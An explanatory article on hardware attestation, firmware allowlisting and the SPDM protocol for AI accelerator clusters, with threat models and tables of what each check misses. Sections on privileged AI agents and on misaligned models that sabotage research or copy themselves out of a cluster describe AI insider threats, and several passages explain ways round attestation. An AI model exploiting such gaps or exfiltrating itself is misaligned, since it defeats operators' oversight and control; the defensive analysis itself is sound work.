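# Hardware attestation and device allowlisting for AI accelerators and training clusters

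## What do attestation and allowlisting check in an AI cluster?

In hardware attestation, a device uses cryptography to prove to a remote party what it is and what firmware it runs. Firmware is software stored on the device that gives low-level control of its hardware. An allowlist is a list of the devices, device types or firmware versions that an operator accepts; the operator refuses anything else. Operators use the two together because a signed report about a device is of little use without a list to compare it with.

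Attestation and allowlisting are not specific to AI. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for remote attestation, gives the example of a bank whose back-end system might refuse to transact with a machine in an unknown state. Another example is a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only to devices that pass attestation. An AI training cluster raises the same problem on a larger scale. It consists of many servers on a fast network. Each server contains several accelerators (chips, mostly GPUs, that do the arithmetic of training), and many of its parts run their own code.

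### The parts of an accelerator server

NVIDIA publishes firmware lists for its servers. The *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* (August 2026) covers a server with eight GPUs and gives firmware versions for 21 kinds of component, grouped by function.

| Part | Function |
|---|---|
| GPUs | Do the training computation; their start-up firmware is the VBIOS |
| Host processors | Run the operating system and pass work to the GPUs; their start-up firmware is the system BIOS |
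| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Manages the server independently of its operating system; the GPU tray has a similar controller |
| Network cards | Connect the server to the rest of the cluster and to management networks |
| NVSwitch chips | Connect the GPUs to one another |
| PCIe switches | Connect processors, cards and drives inside the server |
| Drives | Store the operating system and data |
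| Programmable logic chips (CPLDs and an FPGA) | Handle board-level control, such as the order in which parts power up |
| Trusted platform module (TPM) | Protects keys and stores records of what the server booted |
| External roots of trust | Separate security chips that vouch for the firmware of other parts, such as the BMC |
| Power supplies | Convert and regulate power; each has three firmware images |

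One server model can come in several variants. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists drives from three makers, power supplies from two, and retimers, which are small chips that refresh signals as they cross the board. It also lists four TPM versions for the same release and different VBIOS versions for the H100 and the H200. An allowlist for this model would have to include several acceptable values for what looks like one part.

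Some parts run firmware but cannot attest to it. NVIDIA lists the parts that can sign a report in the GB200 rack's switch tray, which links the rack's GPUs: the BMC, the FPGA, the tray's processor, the NVSwitch chips and the TPM. The firmware inventory in NVIDIA's switch BMC manual also includes a CPLD, which is not on that list. Power supplies also seem unable to attest to their firmware. NVIDIA gives firmware versions for those in the GB200 rack's power shelf, but a power supply usually has no protected key to identify itself.

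None of these lists includes cables. A plain copper cable has no processor to hold a key, so operators have to rely on inspection and purchase records to check that it is the right cable and that nothing is hidden inside it or its connector.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. If one bit of the file changes, the hash changes, and nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same hash. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST report (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), calls the hash of a piece of firmware, a configuration file or a similar item a measurement. NVIDIA's switch tray uses SHA-384, which produces a 384-bit hash. A reference value is the measurement that approved firmware should produce.

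A device uses its private key to create a digital signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message. A signature on a measurement shows which key signed the value, but the verifier needs a list of accepted values to decide whether that value is good.

The verifier also needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to a real GPU. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or organisation. The manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, the intermediate key may sign one for a further key, and the last certificate in the chain covers the device. The verifier stores only the manufacturer's root certificate and follows the chain from the device up to it. (How the chip gets its own key belongs to a later section.)

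The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, with each request, and the device includes it in what it signs. This stops an attacker from answering with an old report. NVIDIA's manual for the BlueField network card's BMC requires a new 32-byte random value for every request. The nonce shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may have recorded the values it reports at boot and signed them much later.

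### Secure boot and measured boot

A server starts in stages, and each stage loads the next. Under secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next piece of code and refuses to run it if the signature is missing or comes from an unapproved key. Under measured boot, each stage hashes the next piece of code, records the hash and runs the code regardless of the result. The root of trust is the starting component that everything later assumes to be sound. Bartock and colleagues accordingly separate it into a part that verifies and a part that measures.

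Secure boot relies on an allowlist of signers. In the July 2026 release for the DGX H100 and H200, for example, NVIDIA added a 2023 Microsoft key to the Secure Boot keys and signed the addition with its own platform key. Because secure boot checks the signer, old firmware with a known flaw still passes if its signature is valid, unless another mechanism blocks it.

Measured boot commonly stores its record in a TPM. Firmware cannot write a chosen value into the registers that hold the boot record. It can only extend them:

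new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two values end to end. The final value depends on every measurement and their order, so malicious code that runs late in the boot cannot erase the evidence that it was loaded. On the GB200 switch tray, NVIDIA uses two of these registers for the core start-up firmware, its drivers and its security settings. The TPM signs the registers' contents for a remote verifier.

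Secure boot stops unapproved code from running but does not by itself give a remote party evidence of what ran. Measured boot records that evidence without blocking anything, and attestation relies on its measurements. Attestation also checks more than authentication, which establishes only which device is responding. A GPU with a valid certificate but outdated firmware passes authentication, but a verifier with a strict firmware allowlist will still reject it.

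### Who does what

Birkholz and colleagues describe the parties to an attestation as roles, and one organisation or machine may hold several of them.

- The attester is the device under examination. It produces evidence, which is a set of claims about its own state.
- The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and a policy, and issues a result.
- The relying party acts on the result, for example by releasing a key or admitting a machine to a network.
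- The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device can measure and sign correctly.
- The reference value provider, again typically the manufacturer, supplies the values that acceptable firmware should produce.

NVIDIA is both the endorser and the reference value provider for its networking products, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. A customer can run its own verifier but must still trust NVIDIA on which devices are genuine and what their firmware hashes should be.

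The allowlist serves as the verifier's policy. RFC 9334 mentions several possible tests, including membership in a set of reference values, which is an allowlist. The relying party treats a device as non-compliant until it receives a positive result. The device can get this result from the verifier and present it to the relying party like a passport, or the relying party can forward the device's evidence to the verifier, as an employer does with a background check.

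A server complicates this scheme because it contains many attesters, most of which have no direct connection to the outside. RFC 9334 calls such a machine a composite device, in which a lead attester gathers evidence from the others. In the GB200 switch tray, the BMC collects the signed measurements from the external roots of trust, and an outside verifier can fetch them from the BMC or through the management interface of the switch's operating system. NVIDIA notes that the TPM's measurements are not available through the BMC, so a verifier must also use the operating system's interface to get all the measurements.

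### Trusted execution environments

An attester may also be a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area within a machine whose memory the host's operating system and administrators are not supposed to read or alter. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the research organisation MITRE and two companies, names AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX, Arm's CCA and NVIDIA's Confidential Computing as examples. A customer who rents a server can put a model inside a TEE and ask for a signed report that the TEE is real before sending the decryption key. Spina and colleagues object that in most current practice the TEE is checked only once, typically at boot, and that a workload that passes may load unauthorised code afterwards.

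### One check from start to finish

Suppose a company keeps its model weights encrypted and wants to release the key only to approved H100 GPUs. The company's allowlist contains the identifiers of the GPUs it has bought and a measurement, beginning 7f3a (an invented value), for the approved VBIOS version. The check runs as follows.

1. The verifier generates a nonce and sends it to the server, where the driver passes it to the GPU.
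2. The GPU signs a report that contains the nonce and its measurements, and returns it with its certificate chain.
3. The verifier follows the chain to NVIDIA's root certificate, asks whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in it, and checks the signature and the nonce.
4. The verifier looks up the GPU's identifier and its measurements in the allowlist.
5. If everything matches, the verifier issues a positive result and the key server releases the key. Otherwise the key server withholds it.

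Suppose a GPU's expected measurement is 7f3a. The verifier accepts a report containing that value and rejects one containing 19c4, even if the signature is valid. An attacker who changes 19c4 to 7f3a in transit invalidates the signature, and one who resends yesterday's good report is caught because its nonce is old.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which specifies what the company's verifier returns, follows this sequence closely. The result has separate entries for the status of the certificate chain, the signature and the nonce, and for whether the measurements match the reference values. It also gives the GPU's model and unique identifier, whether secure boot is on, and whether the debug facilities are on.

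NVIDIA's GPU attestation does not directly check the driver, which runs on the host processor. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. Assurance about the driver has to come from attestation of the host.

A refusal does not prove tampering either. NVIDIA warned that a legitimate repair, which permanently switches off faulty memory channels on Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation), changed their measurements. Older drivers did not recognise the change, so healthy GPUs failed attestation. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, warns that one bad signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected. It adds that a verifier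 has no effect on security if its results go into a log nobody reads.

### Four questions

It helps to check four things separately: whether the device is genuine, whether it is one of the operator's own, whether its firmware is approved, and where it is and who has physical access to it. Otherwise, an operator who sees "passed" may assume that all is well with the machine.

The certificate chain and the signature check genuineness by showing that the report comes from a key the manufacturer certified, provided that the key has stayed inside the chip.

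Checking that a device belongs to the operator requires a list that the manufacturer does not supply. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. They suggest that the owner either store its devices' public keys in the verifier or act as an endorser itself and certify only those devices, which works better when there are many. For GPUs, an operator can check the unique identifier in NVIDIA's attestation result against its own inventory. Without such an inventory, an H100 that belongs to someone else would also pass.

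To check firmware, NVIDIA's verifier fetches the reference file for the VBIOS version that the GPU reports. NVIDIA includes an entry in the file to confirm that its version agrees with the GPU's. A match with this file shows that the firmware is an intact copy of that release, but does not by itself show that the release is recent enough. An operator that has banned an older version has to compare the version number with its own list.

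The report does not show where a GPU is or who has custody of it. NVIDIA's result has no field for the building, the owner or the people with access. The closest field is an optional entry for the GPU's connections to NVSwitch chips in the same machine. A GPU moved to a similar server in another data centre, with the same software, could return the same identity and measurements as before. The Trusted Computing Group lists installation in the expected data centre among the things a cloud verifier's policy may cover, but that information comes from the operator's control of its supply chain and deployments, and the GPU cannot confirm it.

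Location and custody also affect the other answers. Physical possession makes some attacks possible, as Birkholz and colleagues note, so a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its owner's premises and distrust an identical one elsewhere. Someone who extracts a GPU's signing key can forge a report with a valid signature, a fresh nonce and measurements that match the allowlist.

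## Which attackers are these checks meant to stop?

The value of a passed check depends on the attacker. Someone who breaks into a server over the internet can change its software but has no physical access to its chips. A technician in the data centre has that physical access but may have no password. The machine's owner has both kinds of access, and is the attacker if the check is meant to enforce a rule that the owner wants to break.

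The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) as a draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and describes the threats that are new or worse in AI data centres. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to other work. It does describe supply-chain and insider threats, but not how to vet a supplier or an employee.

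### Intruders and tenants

An intruder can take control of the host by taking over a server's operating system or its hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. The intruder may want to copy model weights, corrupt a training run or stay in the machine unnoticed. Spina and colleagues assume that such an attacker can read all unencrypted memory outside a trusted execution environment (TEE), stop and start virtual machines, and tamper with disks and network traffic.

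Attestation helps most against intruders who try to keep their access to a system. Guo and Tomlinson count firmware threats among the most significant for AI data centres, because firmware runs below the operating system with high privileges. Malicious firmware can sit in the BIOS, network cards, GPUs, storage controllers or the baseboard management controller (BMC). It can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk.

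The BMC is especially useful to an intruder because it can change BIOS settings, install firmware and control how the server boots. Guo and Tomlinson list several known weaknesses, including leaked credentials, insecure interfaces that give full remote access, and routes from the BMC into the host. An intruder who steals a BMC password could install an altered BIOS. If the operator then noticed the break-in and wiped the disks, the intruder could still get back in through the BIOS. Measured boot would record a different hash for the altered BIOS, and a verifier would reject the server, if the code doing the measuring was still intact.

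One possible attacker is a tenant who rents a server and leaves altered firmware behind. Some cloud providers rent out whole servers without a hypervisor, an arrangement called bare metal, which gives the tenant full access to the machine. Guo and Tomlinson warn that this makes attacks on UEFI, the modern form of the system BIOS, feasible. The tenant can hide code in the start-up partition of a drive or in the flash memory chip on the motherboard. If the provider only wipes the drive, the code in the flash chip will still be there for the next customer. A provider can reduce this risk by attesting each server between tenants.

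Tenants can also harm one another without changing any firmware. If the provider does not clear a GPU's memory properly after a job, the next tenant may be able to read the leftover data. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research on Rowhammer attacks against GPUs, in which a program accesses memory in a pattern that flips nearby bits. The researchers used this to make models much less accurate. Attestation would not detect either problem, because the firmware measurements would stay correct.

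### Suppliers, couriers and people at the rack

A supplier or courier can plant or swap a component before the operator first switches the hardware on. According to Guo and Tomlinson, states and other attackers target servers, accelerators and network equipment to install backdoors, steal intellectual property or enable sabotage. They add that demand for AI hardware has produced a concentrated and poorly secured supply chain. However, they give no example of a planted component in an AI server. The incidents they cite all involve software, datasets or models, such as a malicious package that attackers added to the dependencies of the PyTorch machine-learning framework in December 2022.

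Planting hardware is also harder than planting software. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), security and AI experts rated attacks by feasibility. They considered hardware supply-chain attacks much harder for amateurs and lone professionals, because these attacks require physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a sustained presence. Small implants can be cheap, but attackers still need access to plant them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

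Attestation can catch a counterfeit GPU, because the counterfeit has no key that the manufacturer has certified. It will probably miss an implant next to a genuine GPU, since the GPU's key and firmware have not changed. It also misses a firmware backdoor that someone at the manufacturer added before signing, because the hash of the compromised firmware becomes the reference value.

An insider with physical access to the rack, such as a technician, contractor or guard, can plug in a device, replace a drive, or fit an interposer, which sits between two components to read or change the signals between them. With enough time, the insider can try to extract an accelerator's signing key. Spina and colleagues exclude attacks that involve opening a chip, probing its circuits or deliberately causing it to make errors, and rely on the cloud provider's physical security to stop them. *SL5 Standard for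 AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, reports that commercial threat models for accelerators also exclude physical attacks.

Other insiders can defeat these checks through software alone. An administrator who can edit the allowlist can approve a malicious operating system kernel and then pass every check. Spina and colleagues address this by giving the vendor's reference values priority over the tenant's allowlist. This works only for components whose vendor publishes such values, and nobody outside the company can supply them for its in-house code.

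### Cloud operators and owners

A cloud customer may distrust the cloud company. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators want protection from malicious tenants. An attested TEE helps the first two groups because it should prevent the operator's administrators from accessing the data or weights.

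The operator can still switch the machine off, and Spina and colleagues say that confidential computing does not guarantee availability. Physical attacks are a bigger problem. Spina and colleagues treat a malicious insider at the cloud provider as an adversary, yet rely on the provider's physical security to stop anyone from probing the chips. A customer who distrusts one administrator may accept this, but it offers little reassurance to one who distrusts the whole company.

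An owner who wants to evade an outside rule, such as an export control on where chips may go, is in an even stronger position. Most operators run attestation to protect themselves, but this owner wants it to fail unnoticed. The owner controls the building, the staff and the network, and can take as long as necessary. A regulator can't rely on an allowlist that the owner maintains, so someone else has to run the verifier and keep the list. Even then, the owner has physical possession of the chips, which the usual threat models exclude.

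### AI agents with privileges on the cluster

Guo and Tomlinson discuss employees, contractors and administrators as insider threats. They add, in a single sentence, that recent advances in AI agents and their autonomy make the agents "insiders" as well.

An AI agent can do much of what an administrator can do from a keyboard. An agent that has obtained privileges could install firmware through a BMC, add an entry to an allowlist, or run an approved program on data it has no permission to use. Attestation would expose altered firmware whether a person or an agent installed it. The allowlist is protected only if the agent cannot edit it or approve its own changes to it. Neither attestation nor the allowlist would detect misuse of an approved program. An agent cannot physically install an interposer, but it might persuade or deceive someone into doing so.

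### RAND's five security levels

RAND classifies attackers by their resources. A system at each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, could probably withstand attackers up to a certain strength, though for SL5 RAND claims only that this is plausible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, in which the resource figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers | People | Time | Budget |
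|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

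The insiders at SL3 have less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, but they already have access. A courier could fall under almost any level, depending on who is paying them.

RAND already expects devices with a root of trust at SL1. The hardware measures become much more demanding from SL3 upwards:

- At SL3, the organisation buys all work devices from suppliers it has reviewed, disables USB ports for unapproved devices and searches the premises for unauthorised devices, for example monthly.
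- At SL4, all hardware undergoes source-code auditing, and the network admits a device only after an automatic check. Model weights in use stay inside a TEE that resists physical attack and runs only audited, signed code.
- At SL5, the organisation formally verifies the most critical hardware, which means proving mathematically that the design is correct. It builds its own hardware or buys from a short list of highly trusted suppliers. Staff inspect devices frequently, for example weekly, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables.

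RAND said in 2024 that hardware auditing had a particularly large gap for network cards and GPUs, and that confidential computing on GPUs did not protect against physical attacks at the time. RAND includes insiders among the attackers at SL3 but does not ask for a TEE that resists physical attack until SL4. An SL3 organisation therefore depends on locked doors, staff screening and restricted interfaces to the weights to stop an insider at the rack.

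These levels are a guide for security teams, and RAND says they are not a compliance standard. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND itself thought nobody could achieve SL5 at the time. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, but these would have limited connectivity and fixed software.

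### The threat model of the SL5 Standard

Version 0.1 of the standard by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026, takes its name and its assumed attacker from RAND's top security level. The attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. It may use insiders, compromised suppliers, physical intrusion, network attacks, side channels (clues to secrets, such as timing or power use) and inputs designed to compromise AI systems.

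The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own AI research. In 2024, RAND considered only the theft of weights. The SL5 Standard also covers research, software, and the inputs and outputs of models, and it aims to preserve the integrity and availability of these assets as well as their secrecy. Firmware checks therefore also serve to stop sabotage. Altered firmware that quietly spoils a training run is an attack under the SL5 Standard, but it falls outside RAND's 2024 scope because nothing is stolen.

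Thiergart and colleagues also address AI models that an attacker has compromised or that are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Such a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the cluster, which they call a distinct form of insider threat. They say that defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against such models, but that this revision contains no mitigations specific to misaligned AI. The overlap seems real for altered firmware and stolen credentials, but it is less clear for a model whose job already requires broad access to research systems.

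### What each control stops

In the table below, "attestation" covers checks against the manufacturer's certificates and reference values, and "allowlist" covers what the operator's own list adds to those checks. The entries assume that someone acts on a failed check and that the device's signing key is still secret.

| Attacker or problem | Attestation stops | An allowlist stops | Neither stops |
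|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder with control of the host | Altered firmware, at the next check | Old firmware with a valid signature and known flaws | Theft of unencrypted data through approved software |
| Tenant who leaves firmware behind | Changes to firmware that the server measures | A return to an old release | Changes to parts that cannot attest; reading data left in GPU memory |
| Supplier or courier | Counterfeits without a certified key | Genuine devices that the operator did not order | Hidden implants; backdoors the manufacturer has signed |
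| Insider at the rack | Altered firmware; counterfeit replacements | Unlisted devices | Probing and key extraction |
| Distrusted cloud operator | A fake or altered TEE | TEE firmware the customer considers too old | Shutdown; physical attacks on the chip |
| Owner evading a rule | Altered firmware, if an outsider runs the verifier | Unlisted chips or firmware, if an outsider keeps the list | Moving unaltered chips; refusing the check |
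| AI agent with privileges | Altered firmware | Unapproved firmware, if the agent cannot edit the list | Misuse of approved tools |
| Authorised person misusing approved code | Nothing | Nothing, while the code stays on the list | Copying or corrupting data the code can reach |
| Flaw in approved firmware | Nothing | Nothing, until the operator removes that version | Attacks that use the flaw before then |

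The allowlist matters most against rollback, in which an attacker reinstalls old, validly signed firmware with known flaws. Spina and colleagues have the verifier enforce a minimum version to prevent this.

Misuse of approved code is harder to prevent because each action can look legitimate. Thiergart and colleagues describe "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines individually authorised operations to extract data. For example, a cluster might allow one program to read model weights for debugging and another to export logs. An attacker who writes the weights into the logs can then export them using only approved code. Spina and colleagues give a smaller example, in which an attacker changes a value in memory that marks a user as an administrator. The program's code is unchanged, so its hash still matches.

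An attacker can also get past the checks by exploiting a flaw in approved firmware, because the device accurately reports its firmware version and the verifier finds that version on the allowlist. Removing the version from the list once the flaw is discovered blocks later use but cannot undo what the attacker has already done. It may also take uncompromised machines out of service until the operator can install a repaired version.

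## How does a chip prove its identity and firmware?

A chip that supports attestation contains a random number that nobody outside the chip is supposed to know. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), a specification from an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, calls this number the unique device secret (UDS). Only the chip's key-generation function may read the UDS, and nobody may overwrite it after provisioning, the manufacturing stage when the chip receives its identity.

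The chip can generate the UDS itself, or a machine in the factory can generate it and write it into the chip. The Open Compute Project recommends letting the chip do it, because the secret then never leaves the chip. Manufacturers often prefer to inject the secret because this is faster. Factory equipment can also compare random numbers across many chips and detect weaknesses that no single chip would reveal. Bernstein and colleagues exploited such weaknesses in 2013 to factor RSA keys from certified smart cards. However, anyone who compromises the factory's equipment can copy an injected secret. The specification requires manufacturers to report which method they use.

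The chip derives an identity key pair from the UDS. The private key stays inside the chip, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the public key. The Open Compute Project compares this identity to a "trustworthy serial number". Anyone can copy a printed serial number, but a copied public key is useless without the matching private key.

The chip also generates an attestation key pair to sign its reports, and uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. The identity key should last as long as the chip, while the owner can replace the attestation key. An owner can also issue its own certificate for the chip's identity key. If the owner replaces the manufacturer's certificates with its own, perhaps to save storage, the owner can't securely reset the device in the field and has to send it back to the manufacturer.

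### How DICE ties a key to firmware

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a design from the Trusted Computing Group, makes a chip's keys depend on the firmware it runs. The chip starts in layers. Before a layer hands over control, it hashes the next layer's code and computes a new secret from its own secret and that hash:

Sₙ₊₁ = HMAC(Sₙ, H(code of layer n+1)), where S₀ = UDS

H is an ordinary hash function. HMAC is a hash that requires a key, here Sₙ, and nobody can recover the key from the output. Each layer must erase or lock its own secret before the next layer runs, so the next layer receives only the secret computed for it, which it uses to generate its key pair.

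Suppose a chip has two layers of replaceable code, a small start-up program and the main firmware. The start-up program gets S₁ and the main firmware gets S₂. The table uses invented, shortened values.

| Case | Hash of start-up program | Hash of main firmware | S₁ | S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved code | 3c08 | 7f3a | 51e0 | c4d7 |
| Altered main firmware | 3c08 | 19c4 | 51e0 | 08ba |
| Altered start-up program | a65b | 7f3a | e93f | 7712 |

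If an attacker replaces the main firmware, the start-up program computes S₂ from 19c4 and gets 08ba, so the altered firmware has a different key from the approved firmware. The altered firmware cannot compute c4d7, because that requires S₁, which the start-up program has already erased. Altering the start-up program changes both secrets, even if the main firmware stays the same.

During start-up, the chip issues a certificate for each derived key and includes the hash of the code that received the key, so the verifier does not need to know the new key in advance. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes this for a network card. The factory installs a certificate for the card in write-protected memory, and the card generates two more each time it starts. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable code, and the other contains a hash of the runtime firmware.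 The key certified by the last certificate signs the card's measurements.

DICE also limits the damage from a leaked secret. If a flaw in the main firmware exposes S₂, an attacker can sign reports as that version of the firmware on that chip. Repaired firmware has a different hash, so the chip computes a new S₂ that the attacker cannot work out from the old one. But the old key still produces valid signatures for the old version, so the verifier has to reject that version.

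The Open Compute Project makes DICE optional, and a device may derive its attestation key without a firmware hash. If it does, the key stays the same when the firmware changes, so the verifier has to rely on the measurements in the signed report.

### An SPDM exchange, step by step

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines the messages that carry the certificates and measurements. DMTF, an industry association for IT management standards, publishes it. Its *SPDM Specification* dates version 1.0 to October 2019 and version 1.4 to May 2025. The SPDM collection became an international standard in February 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

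In SPDM, a requester queries a responder. In a server, the requester might be the baseboard management controller (BMC) and the responder a GPU or network card. Both keep a transcript of their messages, and later signatures cover parts of it.

The requester first asks which versions of SPDM the responder supports and should pick the highest one they share. They then compare capabilities and cryptographic algorithms. If no later signature covered this negotiation, an attacker on the connection could remove the strong algorithms from the list and then break the weak one that remained. *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023) notes that the standard does not say how to choose among shared algorithms.

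SPDM 1.4 adds algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), two devices cannot combine one of these with a traditional algorithm for the same purpose, so they have no fallback if the chosen algorithm proves weak. Devices can only use functions supported by the SPDM version they share, and NVIDIA lists SPDM 1.1 for attestation on its recent network products.

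Next, the requester retrieves the responder's certificate chain. Without a certificate, an attacker could generate a new key pair, sign everything correctly and claim to be any device. A device has up to eight slots for chains per signing algorithm, so it can store both the manufacturer's chain and the owner's. A requester that has already stored the chain can save time by asking only for its hash.

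However, certificates are public, so a counterfeit device can present a copy of a genuine device's certificate. The requester therefore sends a challenge with a nonce, and the responder signs the nonce and the transcript with its private key. The counterfeit fails because it doesn't have the key. If the requester skipped the challenge and asked for no other signature, the copied certificate would be enough. Without the nonce, the counterfeit might pass by replaying an old signature. SPDM makes the challenge optional, but the Open Compute Project requires it.

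The requester then asks for measurements, again with a nonce. This step is needed because a genuine device running altered firmware can pass the challenge. SPDM also allows unsigned measurements, which anyone on the connection can change. Cremers and colleagues left these out of their analysis because they provide no authentication. They also found that the integrity of signed measurements does not depend on an earlier challenge, although the standard recommends completing one first.

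A verifier can request only some of a device's measurements. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, a manual for the BlueField network card, includes an example request for only measurements 2 and 5, although the default covers all of them. A verifier that requests only those two learns nothing about the rest of the firmware.

Finally, the two sides can set up an encrypted session. The certificate-based version usually uses a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each side sends a temporary public value and both compute the same secret. The responder signs the transcript, and both sides confirm that they have the same keys. Without an encrypted session, an attacker can let the genuine device pass every check and then read or alter the data that follows.

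The session also helps against a relay attack, in which a false device forwards the verifier's requests to a genuine one and returns its responses. The nonce is fresh and the signature is valid, so checking them does not reveal the relay. *PRA-TLS* (2026), which analyses a protocol for attesting applications in trusted execution environments, lists relay attacks separately from replay, tampering and forgery. It counters relays by binding the host's identity to the code it runs. With SPDM, the verifier can send its secrets through an encrypted session that ends inside the genuine device, so a relay can forward the data but not read it.

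By default, only the responder (the device) proves its identity. Unless it also requests authentication from the requester (the host), an attacker can pose as the host and open a session with a real device.

The checks take little time. *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (Alves, Albertini and Simplicio, 2023) reports that SPDM set-up took tens of milliseconds on virtual devices. Encrypting all the traffic slowed sequential reads and writes on a virtual hard drive by several orders of magnitude, though a device with dedicated encryption hardware should do much better.

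### How the verifier judges the report

The verifier first checks the certificate chain, the signature and the nonce, because until these pass, the report could come from anyone. It also needs to know which identifiers the certificates use. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* explains that this older card stores its firmware hash under an identifier officially reserved for a different field, so a verifier that strictly follows the current list of identifiers could misread the certificate.

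The verifier also checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in the chain, for instance after a key leaked. A signature made with a stolen key still passes verification, so revocation may be the only sign of a problem. Caching can undermine this check. SPDM developers told Cremers and colleagues that devices may keep certificates between connections to save memory. SPDM checks a certificate's validity only when the device stores it, so a certificate that has since expired could still pass. A certificate that has since been revoked could also pass unless the verifier checks again.

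After confirming that the report is authentic, the verifier compares its measurements with the reference values. The Open Compute Project also describes a weaker policy, in which the verifier accepts whatever a device reports on first use and rejects only later changes. This requires no reference values from the manufacturer, but a device altered before delivery will pass as long as its measurements stay the same.

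The attestation report should include the chip's debug state, because a debug interface can let an engineer stop a processor, read its memory or change its code after the chip has measured it. A verifier for production machines should reject a chip with debugging enabled, even if every hash matches.

The security version helps the verifier catch rollback. The manufacturer raises this number when a release fixes a security flaw, and it may stay the same through several ordinary releases. A verifier that sets a minimum security version can reject all the flawed releases before a fix without listing their hashes.

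When a device fails a check, the Open Compute Project lets the platform admit it with reduced functions, repair it, isolate it or disable it. A GPU with outdated firmware might only need an update, while one with an invalid certificate should not receive any keys.

### The formal analyses of SPDM

For its first few years, SPDM had very little published security analysis. Cremers and colleagues found only a three-page section on threats in a DMTF white paper, although the specification is almost 200 pages long. They spent six to seven person-months building mathematical models of version 1.2.1 and testing them with the Tamarin prover, a program that tries to prove a security property or find an attack that violates it, but can run out of time or memory before doing either.

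In their models, the attacker controls the whole network and can read, drop, change and insert messages. The attacker can also trick the certificate authority into certifying a false key for an honest device. Tamarin treats the cryptography as perfect, so it checks for errors in how the messages fit together, not for weaknesses in the algorithms.

Cremers and colleagues divided the protocol into four models because it was too complex for Tamarin to handle whole. One model covers attestation, and the other three cover setting up a session with certificates, public keys exchanged in advance, or a secret that both sides already share. They proved that the requester is talking to the holder of the expected key and receives the measurements that this device sent. They also proved that session keys stay secret and that each type of session can authenticate both sides. However, they warned that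 separate models could miss attacks that mix parts of the protocol.

Cremers, Dax and Naska found such an attack when they modelled SPDM 1.2 as a whole in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024). It works against a device that supports both certificates and shared secrets:

1. The attacker starts a certificate-based session. The device does not require a certificate from the requester, so the attacker needs no secret. Both sides compute session keys from the Diffie–Hellman exchange.
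2. The attacker then sends the finishing message for a session based on a shared secret, and authenticates it with the keys from step 1.
3. The device has not recorded which type of session it started. It checks the message against the stored keys, finds that it matches, and treats those keys as proof that the requester has the shared secret.
4. The device opens a session with the attacker as an authenticated partner.

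The attack lets an impostor pose to a device as a legitimate requester, which could give it the access of a trusted host. It does not let a counterfeit GPU forge its measurements. Cremers and colleagues carried out the attack on DMTF's reference software. The flaw, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, affected every version from 1.0.0 to 2.3.1.

To fix the flaw, the device records whether a session began with a shared secret and refuses a finishing message of the wrong type. DMTF changed the standard and released a software patch about two months after receiving the report. Cremers and colleagues then added the fix to their model and proved the main security properties for the whole protocol in under three hours of computing time.

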